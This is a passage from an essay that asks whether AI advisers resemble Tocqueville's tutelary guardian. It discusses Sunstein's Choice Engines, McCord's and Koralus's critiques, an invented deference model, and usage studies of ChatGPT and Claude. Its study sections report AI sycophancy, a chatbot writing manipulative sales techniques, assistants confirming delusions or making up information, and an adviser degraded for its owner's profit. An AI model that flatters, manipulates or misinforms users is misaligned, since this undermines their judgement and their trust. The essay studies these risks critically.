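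### What a defender of Tocqueville could say

A defender of Tocqueville could point out that the Nordic states don't fit his description very well. They fund voluntary organisations and often work through them. Elected municipalities with their own taxing powers run schools and much of the care for the old, which is closer to a New England township than to the French administration he feared. This description seems right to me, but it weakens the defence, because the defender has to admit that a government can provide a great deal while its citizens remain active.

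Some Nordic membership is also weak evidence of civic involvement. At the time of the survey, Swedes and Danes had to join a union to qualify for most social security benefits, and the Lutheran Church had enrolled most Swedes automatically. For this reason, Van Oorschot and Arts left unions and churches out of their count of passive members. The Nordic average was still the highest, though only slightly above the continental one.

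A survey of memberships could also miss the undertakings that nobody begins. This one recorded which of 14 kinds of organisation people belonged to, but not whether they had ever started one or would know how to. It therefore counted an ordinary member the same as a founder. This is a serious gap, but researchers could fill it by counting new associations or by asking people what they would do about a local problem. Until they do, the gap is a reason to doubt the Nordic evidence, but it is not evidence for Tocqueville.

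The hardest problem is working out whether trust or the welfare state came first. People who already trust each other and their officials may be more willing to pay for a large welfare state, and van Oorschot and Arts acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot settle the order. Hayek thought a people's political ideals were as much the effect of its institutions as their cause. If trust came first, the Nordic countries might be slowly using up what they had built earlier. That would explain why they started high, but not why participation rose in Sweden during the decades when, by Tocqueville's argument, it should have fallen. Something else, such as better education, could have raised participation faster than the welfare state lowered it.

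### Using the model as a forecast

These studies test the fall in joint action more directly than the other four predictions drawn from Tocqueville's argument, and on balance they count against it. Public help may replace some charitable work, but people who receive more of it do not generally stop associating. Anyone who uses his model to predict the effects of a new guardian therefore needs to show more than how much it will provide. How it helps may matter more, for instance whether it works through local bodies that people run themselves and whether it follows general rules that leave them free to make their own plans.

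The studies provide much less evidence about judgement. None of the eight scales measures how well people make decisions, and people in the Nordic countries may trust their institutions highly because they are contented wards or because those institutions work well. Most welfare benefits also leave people to use their own judgement. A state pension replaces some of the effort of saving, but the pensioner still decides where to live, how to spend the money and whom to vote for. Tocqueville's guardian would take over those kinds of decisions too, so a welfare state that mainly pays out money is weak evidence about how such a guardian would affect judgement.

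## Why do critics see AI guidance as a tutelary power?

An AI adviser can recommend where to live, what to invest in and whether to change jobs, decisions that the welfare state mostly left to individuals. Some critics think it therefore closely resembles Tocqueville's guardian. Two of them, Brendan McCord and Philipp Koralus, developed their objections in reply to Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who argues that AI guidance can make people better off without making them less free.

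### Sunstein's Choice Engines

Sunstein wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler and later oversaw regulation at the White House. A nudge steers people without taking any option away. For example, an employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan but let them opt out. Sunstein applied the idea to AI in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), developed it at length in *Brave New World?* (2024; final version 2025), and defended it as a liberal idea in *Liberal AI* (2026).

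Sunstein starts from the failures of ordinary nudges, which treat everyone alike. Calorie labels are meant to help people who struggle to control what they eat, but they seem to have more effect on people who don't. Graphic health warnings on sugary drinks have the same problem, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Reports on household energy use save people money on average, yet some people would pay to stop receiving them. Sunstein concludes that a measure can improve the average choice and still do harm overall, if it changes the habits of people who had no problem and makes the rest ashamed. He thinks help should vary from person to person.

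A Choice Engine uses facts about a person to recommend what to choose. Someone buying a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge, and the system returns a few that fit. It does not have to use AI, but a chatbot can serve as one. In 2024 Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked which breed to get. ChatGPT listed eight, and Sunstein, who said he knew a lot about dogs, called the answer excellent.

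He most wants these systems to correct present bias, the tendency to give today's costs and benefits far more weight than later ones. He calls the future "Laterland", a country we are not sure we will ever visit. Costs that people impose on their future selves are called "internalities", by analogy with externalities, the costs they impose on others. His example is a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 over ten years. A buyer with present bias notices the $800 but gives too little weight to the savings. A Choice Engine could rank the cars Good, Better and Best, or show a single car labeled Best For You.

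Researchers disagree about how often car buyers make this mistake. Some of the studies Sunstein cites find that buyers respond to changes in petrol prices, and that telling them more about fuel costs doesn't change what they buy, which suggests they had already considered fuel costs. He also cites Gillingham and colleagues, who found that buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car to save a dollar of future fuel costs, discounted at 4% a year.

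Even buyers that short-sighted should take Sunstein's car. If the $8,000 in savings arrives evenly over the ten years, it is worth about $6,490 today at the same discount rate. The buyers in that study would value it at between $1,040 and $2,530, which is still more than $800. So anyone who turns the car down either is unusually short-sighted or has another reason, such as wanting a bigger engine or not having the $800. Present bias is more likely to change the decision when the savings are closer to the extra price. If the car saved only $4,000, the same buyers would value the savings at between $520 and $1,270, and those at the lower figure would refuse a car that would leave them more than $2,400 better off.

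Sunstein distinguishes several degrees of paternalism, or steering or overriding people's choices for their own good. An engine that just lists suitable options may not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of choices it rates as bad, such as extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic one forbids those choices or makes them extremely difficult. He doesn't define the mild degree, but ranking one car at the top seems to qualify, since the buyer can ignore the ranking.

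He wants people to keep a wide freedom to opt out, mainly because they care about different things. But he calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", and thinks rampant present bias and large internalities could outweigh it. For those reasons, he finds the case for compulsory fuel-economy standards plausible, even though they limit what anyone can buy. He also writes about engines that the law would authorise or even require. An engine required by law would be much closer to the administration Tocqueville feared than a shopping assistant is.

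Sunstein acknowledges that an AI engine may work from too little information, have biases or serve the interests of whoever built it. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques, with remarks about ethics at the beginning and end. In *Liberal AI*, he writes that illiberal AI is already in place. As a remedy, he would update consumer protection law, and he suggests restricting hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than another on offer.

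### Agency without autonomy

McCord, the founder of the Cosmos Institute, replies to *Liberal AI* in the institute's *Brave New Nudge*. His reply doesn't depend on any of these risks, as he argues that the greatest danger of a Choice Engine is that it works.

McCord distinguishes agency, which is getting what you want, from autonomy, which is deciding by your own judgement what to want. He thinks Sunstein treats them as one. A good engine increases agency. McCord imagines a woman who asks an engine about cars, accepts its recommendation and ends up with a better car than she would have picked. She never weighed one feature against another or asked herself what mattered to her, so she learned nothing about choosing. Doing this once is trivial, but McCord worries about a decade in which she makes every significant choice this way, because he accepts John Stuart Mill's view that judgement, like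 a muscle, grows only through use. She would still have every option and get good results, but her judgement would be too weak for opting out to mean much.

Sunstein treats the right to opt out as a protection that a dissatisfied user can always fall back on, but a user has to notice that a recommendation is bad before rejecting it. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT about dogs, he could tell that its list was good because he already knew about them, presumably from other sources. Someone who had only ever asked an engine about dogs couldn't have checked the same list before accepting it, so the right to opt out would protect them less.

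McCord makes a related point about Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. As McCord reads *Liberal AI*, Sunstein infers that the case for leaving people alone gets weaker if AI can gather that knowledge. McCord replies that much of it doesn't exist until people act and live with the consequences. A driver may find out that she hates sitting high up only after a month in a tall car, so no system could collect that knowledge earlier. Once she has found out, an AI system could use her experience and that of thousands of drivers like her. McCord's argument is therefore stronger for choices that people make only once or twice, such as a career, than for choices that thousands of similar people have already made.

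### Whose standard?

Choice Engines are meant to guide people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and free of biases. This unbiased chooser is hypothetical, so somebody has to construct her. A woman who spends her savings on a trip to Rome may be suffering from present bias, or she may sensibly want to see Rome while she can still walk round it. Her bank statement would be the same in both cases. McCord argues that the engine ends up settling such questions and then assesses the real person against its model of the unbiased one.

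He calls the result constitutional drift, meaning that priorities move from the person to the system. At first, a person's preferences are her own. She accepts a recommendation from the engine and is pleased with it. That choice then partly shapes what she wants next. After enough rounds, her preferences and the engine's recommendations match, and she feels that she has become more rational.

McCord goes too far when he writes that the standard "necessarily" comes from the engine. In Sunstein's proposal, people tell the engine what they care about, and he suggests that it could show rankings both with and without the costs to other people. A buyer who sees that a car ranks first because of its fuel savings can reply that she doesn't care about fuel. But Sunstein also imagines a short version of an engine, called Keep It Simple, and a long one, called Tell Me Everything. AI would assign people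 to one or the other by predicting which they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. That prediction would determine how much the buyer sees, so she may not learn that there was anything to dispute.

Parents, friends and advertisers shape people's standards too. Someone can come to love opera by following a friend's advice for ten years, and nobody would say the friend had taken over her mind. So a change in someone's standards isn't bad in itself. But the usual evidence can't distinguish a user whose taste has improved from one who has simply absorbed the recommendation engine's taste, because both will accept most recommendations and say they are satisfied.

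Koralus (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* argues that people discover some of their values by making decisions, so AI aids that take part in most decisions could narrow the criteria people use, including those for deciding whether to keep using the aids. Koralus's agreement with McCord is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, because Koralus cites an interview with McCord and, according to the biographical note in McCord's *AI*, the Cosmos Institute launched in 2024 with the creation of the Oxford lab where Koralus works.

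### How deference feeds itself

McCord says Sunstein needed Tocqueville but did not cite him. McCord uses the term "ratchet" for his own version of Tocqueville's decline through disuse. The more an engine outperforms a person, the more sense it makes for her to defer. The more she defers, the less she practises, and the further ahead the engine gets. Tocqueville had seen the same pattern in local government.

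An invented example illustrates the ratchet. Suppose that a person's skill at choosing starts at 60, an engine's skill is 75, and the outcome of each decision gets the same score as the skill of whoever made it. Each decision she makes alone adds a point to her skill, up to a limit of 80, and each one she delegates subtracts a point. The table compares the results after 20 decisions for a person who always delegates, one who alternates (starting with a decision of her own) and one who always chooses for herself.

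| | Skill after 20 decisions | Average result, engine at 75 | Average result, engine at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant delegator | 40 | 75 | 95 |
| Alternator | 60 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| Independent chooser | 80 | 69.5 | 69.5 |

With the engine at 75, anyone who looks only at the next decision will defer, and will have a stronger reason to do so each time, because the gap between the engine and the delegator's own judgment grows from 15 points to 35. The delegator also has the best average over the 20 decisions. The independent chooser does worse than the engine for the first 15, equals it on the 16th and then beats it. From the 21st decision on, she scores 80 every time, and by the 42nd she has made up all the points she lost. A person who expects to make hundreds of these decisions should therefore practise, even if she cares only about results, although the first 20 decisions on their own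 would favour deferring.

With the same numbers, someone who refuses the engine from the start loses 120 points in total before her own judgement is as good as the engine's. If she delegates 20 decisions before opting out, she loses 630 points, more than five times as many, even though her right to opt out hasn't changed.

The alternator shows that the ratchet can be stopped. Her skill stays at 60 as long as she sticks to her rule, but the rule also gives her the lowest average of the three. These results all assume that each delegated decision lowers skill by a point. If people learn from reading the engine's reasons, delegating might leave their skill unchanged or even raise it. Only evidence, including the studies of students and programmers that McCord cites, can show which happens.

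If the engine is set at 95 instead, deferring gives the independent chooser a better result on every decision, however much she practises, because she never gets above 80 on her own. The objection to deferring then has to rest on the worth of the skill itself. McCord is willing to rest it there, since he thinks that a person whose welfare comes from her own judgement and a person whose welfare comes from an engine's are in opposite positions with regard to freedom. But he also uses the ratchet as a warning, and the part about results gets weaker every time the engines improve.

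Even then, there is still a practical reason to keep the skill. Suppose the engine's owner starts using it for profit at the users' expense, and the quality of its advice falls from 95 to 50. The independent chooser, whose skill is 80, can stop listening. The constant delegator, whose skill is 40, still does better by following its advice, even if she finds out what has happened. McCord adds that she is the least likely to find out, because manipulators exploit the same habit of deferring that good engines create. How much this matters depends on how likely such a change is. The regulation Sunstein wants would make it less likely, and outside testers could detect the fall in quality for users who couldn't.

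McCord expects people with strong habits of deliberation to use engines for information but make their own judgements, while others let the engines judge for them. He expects existing inequalities in parenting and education to lead to inequality in self-rule as a result. This is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence for it. One study he cites also complicates the prediction, because it found that people who knew more about AI were worse at judging their own performance when they used it.

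Sunstein's best answer to the ratchet predates McCord's essay. In an Oxford seminar called *Second-order agency*, he argued that people want to make choices, but they also want to decide which choices to make themselves. When choosing is a burden, they may prefer to leave it to a doctor, an employer or an AI system. An institution that makes them choose anyway overrides what they want, which he calls "choice-requiring paternalism".

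Sunstein's reply is strong against anyone who would make people choose for themselves. McCord instead wants developers to build tools that leave their users more capable. The reply is less convincing against the ratchet, because deciding when to defer also takes judgement. In the invented example, a person would have to know that her skill could reach 80 if she practised. If she has always delegated, she has never seen herself do better than 60 and has little reason to suspect that she could.

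### Power over what people think

McCord's second essay, *Greatness and the Machine*, began as a lecture at the Normandy château where Tocqueville wrote *Democracy in America*, according to the Cosmos Institute. McCord stresses that AI would govern both thought and action in private, one person at a time. He also values the formalities Tocqueville defended, because their delays let people ask whether they should want what they are about to get. Sunstein mentions as a convenience that an engine could rank cars for someone in a second or two, but McCord would count the missing delay as a loss.

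His main example is an invented journalist, Elena, who starts using an AI assistant to summarise long documents and sharpen her interview questions, and tells herself that it is like having a good intern. Soon she uses it by default. It adapts to her beat and writing style, she files stories faster than ever, and her editor is delighted. She feels more than ever that she is thinking for herself, but she has stopped pursuing unusual leads. She and her rivals all consult the same source, so they receive the same consensus, and nobody writes the story that would have challenged it.

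The dissenting author Tocqueville described in 1835 knew what he thought but learned to keep quiet. In McCord's example, an AI assistant gives a journalist, Elena, the consensus before she has formed a view, so she has no dissent to suppress. This is the most original part of McCord's argument, but the example combines two changes that could happen separately. Elena loses the habit of finding her own angle, and all the journalists on her beat come to agree. An editor whose paper prints the same stories as every competitor has a good commercial reason to hire somebody who works differently. Competition might therefore break up the agreement, but only if some journalists still knew how to find a story on their own.

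Koralus worries more that AI systems will give people different answers than that they will give everyone the same one. If a health agency puts a warning on every bottle of soda, people who dislike it can complain about it together. If an AI system warns one person and not another, they have no shared experience to argue about. In the extreme case, Koralus suggests, the public would share only a general notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which would give them about as much control as a cookie banner. The personalisation that Sunstein offers as the cure for crude nudges therefore makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for them. Both worries could be justified if the systems frame things differently for each user but rely on the same underlying model.

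Koralus also asks who would control such a system. Few people would hire an assistant that showed them gruesome pictures whenever they reached for a soda, so he infers that many personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the AI. Some people do pay for apps that lock them out of social media, but they set that rule themselves. He thinks that under central control, nudging on the scale AI allows could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". He also cites a study that found no evidence that nudges work once it corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If the study is right, ordinary nudges are less of a threat and less of a help, and his fear depends on AI being much better at steering people than governments have been.

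Koralus's most distinctive argument is that AI guidance could make it harder for a whole society to learn when its assumptions are out of date. In the mid-twentieth century, many workers in Europe and the United States could expect a pension linked to their final salary, so they didn't need to plan. Later reforms made planning necessary, and Koralus thinks the old arrangement had probably left people less able to adapt. A new default may suit today's conditions but leave people with the same problem when conditions change. An AI's recommendations depend on some model of how the world works and will tend to leave out options that rank badly under that model, so users get fewer chances to discover that it is out of date. When people choose separately, their choices test the model, even if many are foolish, and a good central system would gradually remove that test.

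A.E. Snow, one of the two winners of the Cosmos Institute's essay contest, thinks the comparison with Tocqueville may not be gloomy enough. Snow's essay, which the institute published, argues that a tutelary state still needs people who can work, vote, administer and fight, which limits how helpless it can let them become. If AI can do these things, the state loses its reason to form capable citizens, and people become superfluous instead of childlike. Snow sees one hopeful possibility in voluntary associations, which might revive because a chess club still needs players however well a machine plays chess.

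McCord raises an objection that all these critics face. Teachers, parents and traditions also reach people first and shape how they think, yet few people regard a good teacher as a despot. He answers that a good teacher prepares her students to set their own questions, whereas a tutelary power never tries to end people's dependence on it. This follows Tocqueville's own contrast between a guardian and a parent, but lasting dependence isn't enough to make a power tutelary. Patients need doctors all their lives, and a doctor who never teaches them medicine isn't keeping them in childhood. However, a doctor advises on only one part of life, and her patients still use their own judgement in the rest. McCord's comparison is therefore much more convincing for an assistant that people consult about almost everything than for a Choice Engine that helps them buy a refrigerator.

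## How closely do AI advisers fit his description?

Today's AI advisers resemble Tocqueville's guardian more in manner than in power. They are gentle and will help with the smallest matters, but nobody has to obey them, and few people consult them about everything. The table compares the chat assistants most people use with ten features of his description.

| Feature of the guardian | Verdict | Reason |
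|---|---|---|
| Absolute: nobody can refuse or overrule it | Misfit | Users can ignore the advice, argue with it or close the window. |
| Minute: it manages the details of life | Fit | People ask about symptoms, text messages and what to do next, and get an answer. |
| Regular: it is steady where a despot is moody | Partial fit | A company trains one model for everybody, but the model sometimes gives way when a user objects. |
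| Provident: it foresees needs and supplies them | Partial fit | A chat assistant waits for a question. An agent can act before its user notices a need. |
| Mild: it guides without force | Fit | AI advisers encourage people and usually agree with them. |
| Sole agent of people's happiness | Misfit | Friends, relatives, doctors and search engines still give advice too. |
| Uniform rules | Misfit | The advice changes with the person who asks. |
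| Isolated subjects | Partial fit | People consult it alone and cannot see what it tells others, but they need not withdraw from anyone to use it. |
| Elected guardian | Misfit | Users pick a product, but no electorate can remove the company that makes it. |
| Aim of keeping people childlike | Misfit | Companies want customers to come back, which is different from wanting them helpless. |

### How often people hand over their judgement

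Asking for advice is one of the most common things people do with AI. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that practical guidance made up 29% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025, more than any other topic. Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025) notes that more users of its Copilot assistant were seeking guidance on relationships, decisions and life planning. In the 37.5 million conversations Microsoft studied, health information was the top request on phones at every hour of the day (GeekWire, 2025). *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, analysed more than half a million conversations from January 2026 alone in which people asked about their own or their relatives' health. Tocqueville called his power "minute" because it managed details of this kind.

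Many questions to AI advisers are requests for information. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job. These made up about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026. Of these guidance conversations, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

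Asking for advice is also different from giving up the decision. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied who was in charge in 249,834 Claude conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI did all or nearly all the work in 18.2%. Of the conversations with a task to assess, 56% involved work that affected outsiders, was hard to undo or would have serious consequences if it went wrong. Most users reworked what they got, and the share who used it unchanged fell from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for those with the highest stakes.

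This is evidence against seeing users as passive wards, but it measures who controls the work better than who exercises judgement. The AI took charge in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides and in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. Someone who orders ten slides has mostly delegated typing. But someone who describes a pain, asks ten questions and then does exactly what Claude suggests has let Claude decide, even though they led the conversation.

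The results for the most serious tasks are also hard to interpret. The share of conversations in which people mainly adapted the output fell from 60% for consequential work to 52% for high-stakes work, while the share in which they mainly tried to understand it rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues first describe this as closer scrutiny, and later as a possible weakening of human oversight where it matters most. Both are possible, since a person who asks for an explanation may be checking the advice or getting ready to accept it.

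Friction, such as a vague request or an AI mistake, occurred in 49.7% of the conversations. When users responded by challenging the AI's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, a better result or learning 81.5% of the time. Tocqueville valued forms because their delays gave people time to judge, and friction sometimes gives users that time by accident. Such pauses will probably become less common as the models improve.

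Stanford researchers designed this study themselves. Anthropic (2026) gave them access as part of a pilot with three outside institutions, and kept the right to review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But nobody on the Stanford team read the conversations. An AI model labelled them, using instructions the team had refined on ten public conversations per category until the model's labels matched their own. Anthropic warns that some questions in the pilot worked well on public conversations but produced misleading categories on real ones.

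In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for surrendered judgement in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't match her values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made up information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%).

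The measure in the study closest to Tocqueville's concern is "action distortion potential", where someone hands over decisions or actions that involve their values. The study's analysis covered 13,172 conversations where this was moderate or severe, a little under 1% of the sample. In some, users had Claude write all their messages in a romance, including emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Some of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

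Sharma and colleagues found that only 0.018% of conversations contained explicit signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted. That is probably an undercount, because people who regret taking advice don't always tell the adviser.

I think these low rates of moderate and severe cases are reassuring about the dangers the study set out to measure, but they leave out most of what would have worried Tocqueville. Anthropic's summary distinguishes a person who asks "should I send this now?" from one who delegates every decision, and the study's scale rates the first as mild. Tocqueville thought dependence in small matters did more harm, because it happens every day.

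Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment also doesn't cover Tocqueville's contented ward. They don't count deference as disempowering in itself, and they count a lost skill only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. A woman who handed every decision to an adviser that understood her values perfectly would show a high potential for disempowerment, but by their definition she would not actually have been disempowered.

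The problem may be growing. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common, even within the riskiest topics. But people who leave ratings aren't typical. If better models make fewer plain errors for them to complain about, troubling conversations will make up a larger share of those they rate.

None of these studies can track what users do after the conversation ends. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap hotel near an opera house and complains that the suggestion costs too much. The transcript doesn't show whether she booked it anyway. The paper also cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. Almost exactly the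 same share said a chatbot had put them off a purchase. People clearly act on the advice sometimes, but someone who made only one such purchase in a year of asking would still count toward the 57.5%.

### Trusted, but not obeyed

An experiment can show more than a transcript can about whether people obey an AI adviser. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without a discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

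People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI affirmed what they planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. But its advice had no clear effect on how much people donated. The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

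So the AI was mild without being absolute. But this was one decision after a chat of about four minutes, and most people stayed close to the amount they first had in mind. Someone who asks about a rash or a contract may not start with an answer of their own. Anthropic cites a UK AI Security Institute study that found people were very likely to adopt AI guidance, even when the stakes were high.

The experiment also shows how far personal advice can differ from a uniform rule. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 tries. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the people it was talking to. The users seem to have changed the adviser more than it changed them, whereas Tocqueville's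 guardian "fashioned" its citizens "at will".

AI advisers are less regular than the administration Tocqueville described. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised too readily, in 9% of conversations where the user didn't push back and 18% where the user did. Tocqueville would not have feared officials who gave way whenever someone complained. The steadiness comes from the company, which could change the advice a great many people get without asking any of them. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, on invented relationship problems, and its sycophancy on relationship questions was half that of the previous version.

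An adviser that agrees too readily resembles a different figure in *Democracy in America*, a father who tries so hard to please his children that he "reduces his maturity to the level of their juvenile passions". Halikias (2025) draws attention to this passage in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination*. The father keeps his children childish by never telling them they are wrong, rather than by doing everything for them as the guardian does. Users may prefer such an adviser, since Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell well below average only where users had acted against their values and often said they regretted it.

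For most people, AI is one of several sources of advice. In Anthropic's study, 22% of those seeking guidance mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources, and the rest may have done so without mentioning it. But some users told Claude they came because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and about a quarter of the most dependent users in Sharma and colleagues' study had no working support from other people. For these users, AI is closer to the "sole agent" Tocqueville described, though mainly because they lacked other help.

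AI has removed two of the three obstacles earlier rulers faced. The third was the nobles a king couldn't dismiss, and doctors and lawyers are a weak modern equivalent. Their standing doesn't depend on the company behind an AI model, so they can contradict the model, but this only helps people who can get an appointment.

### The judge and the steward

Like the courts that Tocqueville trusted, chat assistants help only when asked. An assistant will help anybody with even a tiny private matter, but the user must first notice the problem and put it into words, which takes some judgement.

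An AI adviser usually hears only one side of a dispute, whereas a court hears both and can have its ruling overturned if it doesn't. Claude's sycophancy rate rose to 25% in conversations about relationships. A common form of this sycophancy was agreeing that a partner or friend was in the wrong, and Anthropic thinks it happened partly because Claude heard only the user's account.

An agent that acts without a fresh request is much closer than a chat assistant to Tocqueville's provident power, which "foresees and supplies" what people need. Unlike a chat assistant, which only gives advice, an agent might renew an insurance policy, decline an invitation and reorder the groceries before its user has thought about any of them. The user still gave the first instruction, perhaps a year earlier, and can cancel it. But she no longer has to notice each need, and she may never learn which alternatives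 the agent passed over.

There is little evidence on this half of the comparison. Shao and colleagues' sample left out Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so their 72% figure describes chat, the form of AI that most resembles a court. If people move their everyday business from chat to agents, AI could come to resemble Tocqueville's guardian much more closely, even if its recommendations stay the same.

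### Can competing companies be a guardian?

Nobody elected the companies that make AI advisers. Tocqueville thought the worst form of democratic despotism would place all the powers of government in a person or body that answered to nobody. When the ruler depends on the people, he argued, the power citizens give up at least serves the nation, so they get something back for their lost independence. An AI model's owners control it, and users get advice in return. An AI company therefore looks like his worst case, but only in its lack of accountability. He was thinking of a body that held every power of the state, whereas AI companies can't tax anyone and must obey the law.

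Users do choose their adviser, and in one respect that choice has more effect than a vote. A single ballot almost never decides an election, but a customer can leave a company just by cancelling. But she can't change how the company treats everyone else, and she may take the same comfort in having chosen her guardian that Tocqueville saw in voters.

The more basic objection is that several competing companies without police or courts are not a sovereign. Tocqueville's guardian has no rival, but someone who dislikes ChatGPT can quickly switch to Claude or Gemini, which gives each company a reason to improve bad advice.

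Halikias's reading of Tocqueville suggests that competition among AI companies might not make users less dependent. He argues that people who refuse to have personal masters end up under impersonal control by the market, public opinion and the state. The clearest example is the factory worker, who in Tocqueville's words "depends in general on the master, but not on a particular master". He can leave any one employer but still has to work for someone. A user could likewise be free to leave every AI company and still be unable to get through the week without an adviser. Competition would then change only who advises her, much as elections changed the officials but left the administration Tocqueville described in place.

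Halikias also helps explain why people might defer to software when they would resent a neighbour's advice. Tocqueville thought that citizens who are alike have little faith in each other, but "an almost unlimited confidence in the judgment of the public". A model trained on an enormous amount of other people's writing has a similar appeal, because a user can follow it without admitting that any person is her superior. The donation experiment fits this explanation, since people trusted the AI more than they trusted human advisers who were ordinary participants. However, they may have trusted the AI simply because it told them more. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, while the humans wrote about 65.

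The comparison with the worker is weakest when it comes to need, because he goes hungry without wages, while someone who gives up her AI adviser can think for longer or ask her sister. The comparison would be stronger if people lost the ability to manage alone, or if employers and public offices began to assume that everyone had an adviser.

Philosophers also disagree about whether impersonal dependence is domination. Halikias contrasts his reading of Tocqueville with the views of Niko Kolodny, who holds that relations of inferiority exist only between individual people, and of Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, who define freedom as independence from a superior's arbitrary will. On Kolodny's view, people who depended on AI in general would have no master, even if they coped badly without it. On Pettit and Skinner's definition, they might still be unfree, because particular managers can alter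 a model that millions of people rely on.

### The manufacturing aristocracy

Tocqueville had already described a private power over dependent people that did not act as their guardian. In a chapter on how industry might create a new aristocracy, he wrote that the factory owner's aim with his workers "is not to govern the latter, but to make use of it". An essay on Tocqueville and technology in The New Atlantis quotes the passage at length. In his account, law or custom had obliged the old landed nobles to help their servants through hard times, while the manufacturer impoverishes his workers and leaves public charity to feed them in a crisis. Tocqueville thought this new aristocracy could be one of the harshest the world had seen.

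These workers lose their abilities too, but from doing one small task all day for somebody else, whereas the guardian's wards lose theirs from having nothing left to decide. A man who spends twenty years making pinheads becomes very quick at it but loses the general ability to direct his own work. Meanwhile, his employer's mind grows, because the employer has a whole business to run. Tocqueville thought that dividing labour in this way robbed most people of their intelligence so that a few could profit.

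This chapter is a problem for McCord's comparison because it shows that Tocqueville didn't think every power that weakens people also looks after them. It also limits what Halikias's reply can prove. Halikias calls the market and the tutelary bureaucracy "democratic cousins", and both may well originate in equality, but people who depend on a manufacturer, unlike those who depend on a guardian, can expect care only while it is profitable.

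Users of AI are customers, so companies have more reason to please them than a mill owner had to please his spinners. But a company can raise its price, cut the number of free messages or withdraw a model when its users are no longer worth serving. Tocqueville's state keeps its wards for life, so they would not have to worry about losing its care. Sharma and colleagues found that some of the most dependent AI users already worried about message limits and about losing their conversations.

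There isn't good evidence that companies want to keep people childlike, either. A company with that aim would be unlikely to build an assistant that explains as much as Claude does. Shao and colleagues found Claude actively teaching in 67% of the conversations they assessed for it. That figure excludes about 30% of the sample, in which users weren't trying to learn anything, but it still represents 117,544 conversations, just under half of the total.

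Across 19 countries, Claude taught about equally often, but in countries whose governments were better prepared for AI, users tried to understand its answers more often and used them directly less often. This slightly supports McCord's prediction that AI will widen the gap between people who use it to help them think and people who rely on it instead of thinking.

Dependence could also grow without anyone intending it. Companies have trained models partly on what users like, and users seem to like some of the riskiest conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the systems that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and found that it did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering replies. In a 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic acknowledged that business incentives could lead an AI to exploit people's feelings for engagement or revenue. The company now says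 that Claude should preserve users' autonomy and avoid fostering excessive engagement. Tocqueville's guardian had neither the commercial incentives nor the instruction to preserve autonomy.

### Would people get tired of it?

Tocqueville's description of the Americans suggests that they would be poorly suited to life under a guardian. He thought they lived in "the happiest condition in the world", but he found them anxious and always busy. Since nobody's rank was fixed, the poor worked to rise and the rich to avoid falling. He thought equality produced both these people and a flock of timid animals, and it is hard to see how the first would turn into the second.

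*Tocqueville and Artificial Intelligence, Part II*, an essay written for the Cosmos Institute's contest, applies this to AI. During the pandemic, algorithms fed people one Netflix episode after another, but people eventually got bored and went out for a walk. The essay argues that lonely people will tire of AI companions in the same way, because some loneliness and restlessness is part of being human, and that we shouldn't want to be rid of all of it.

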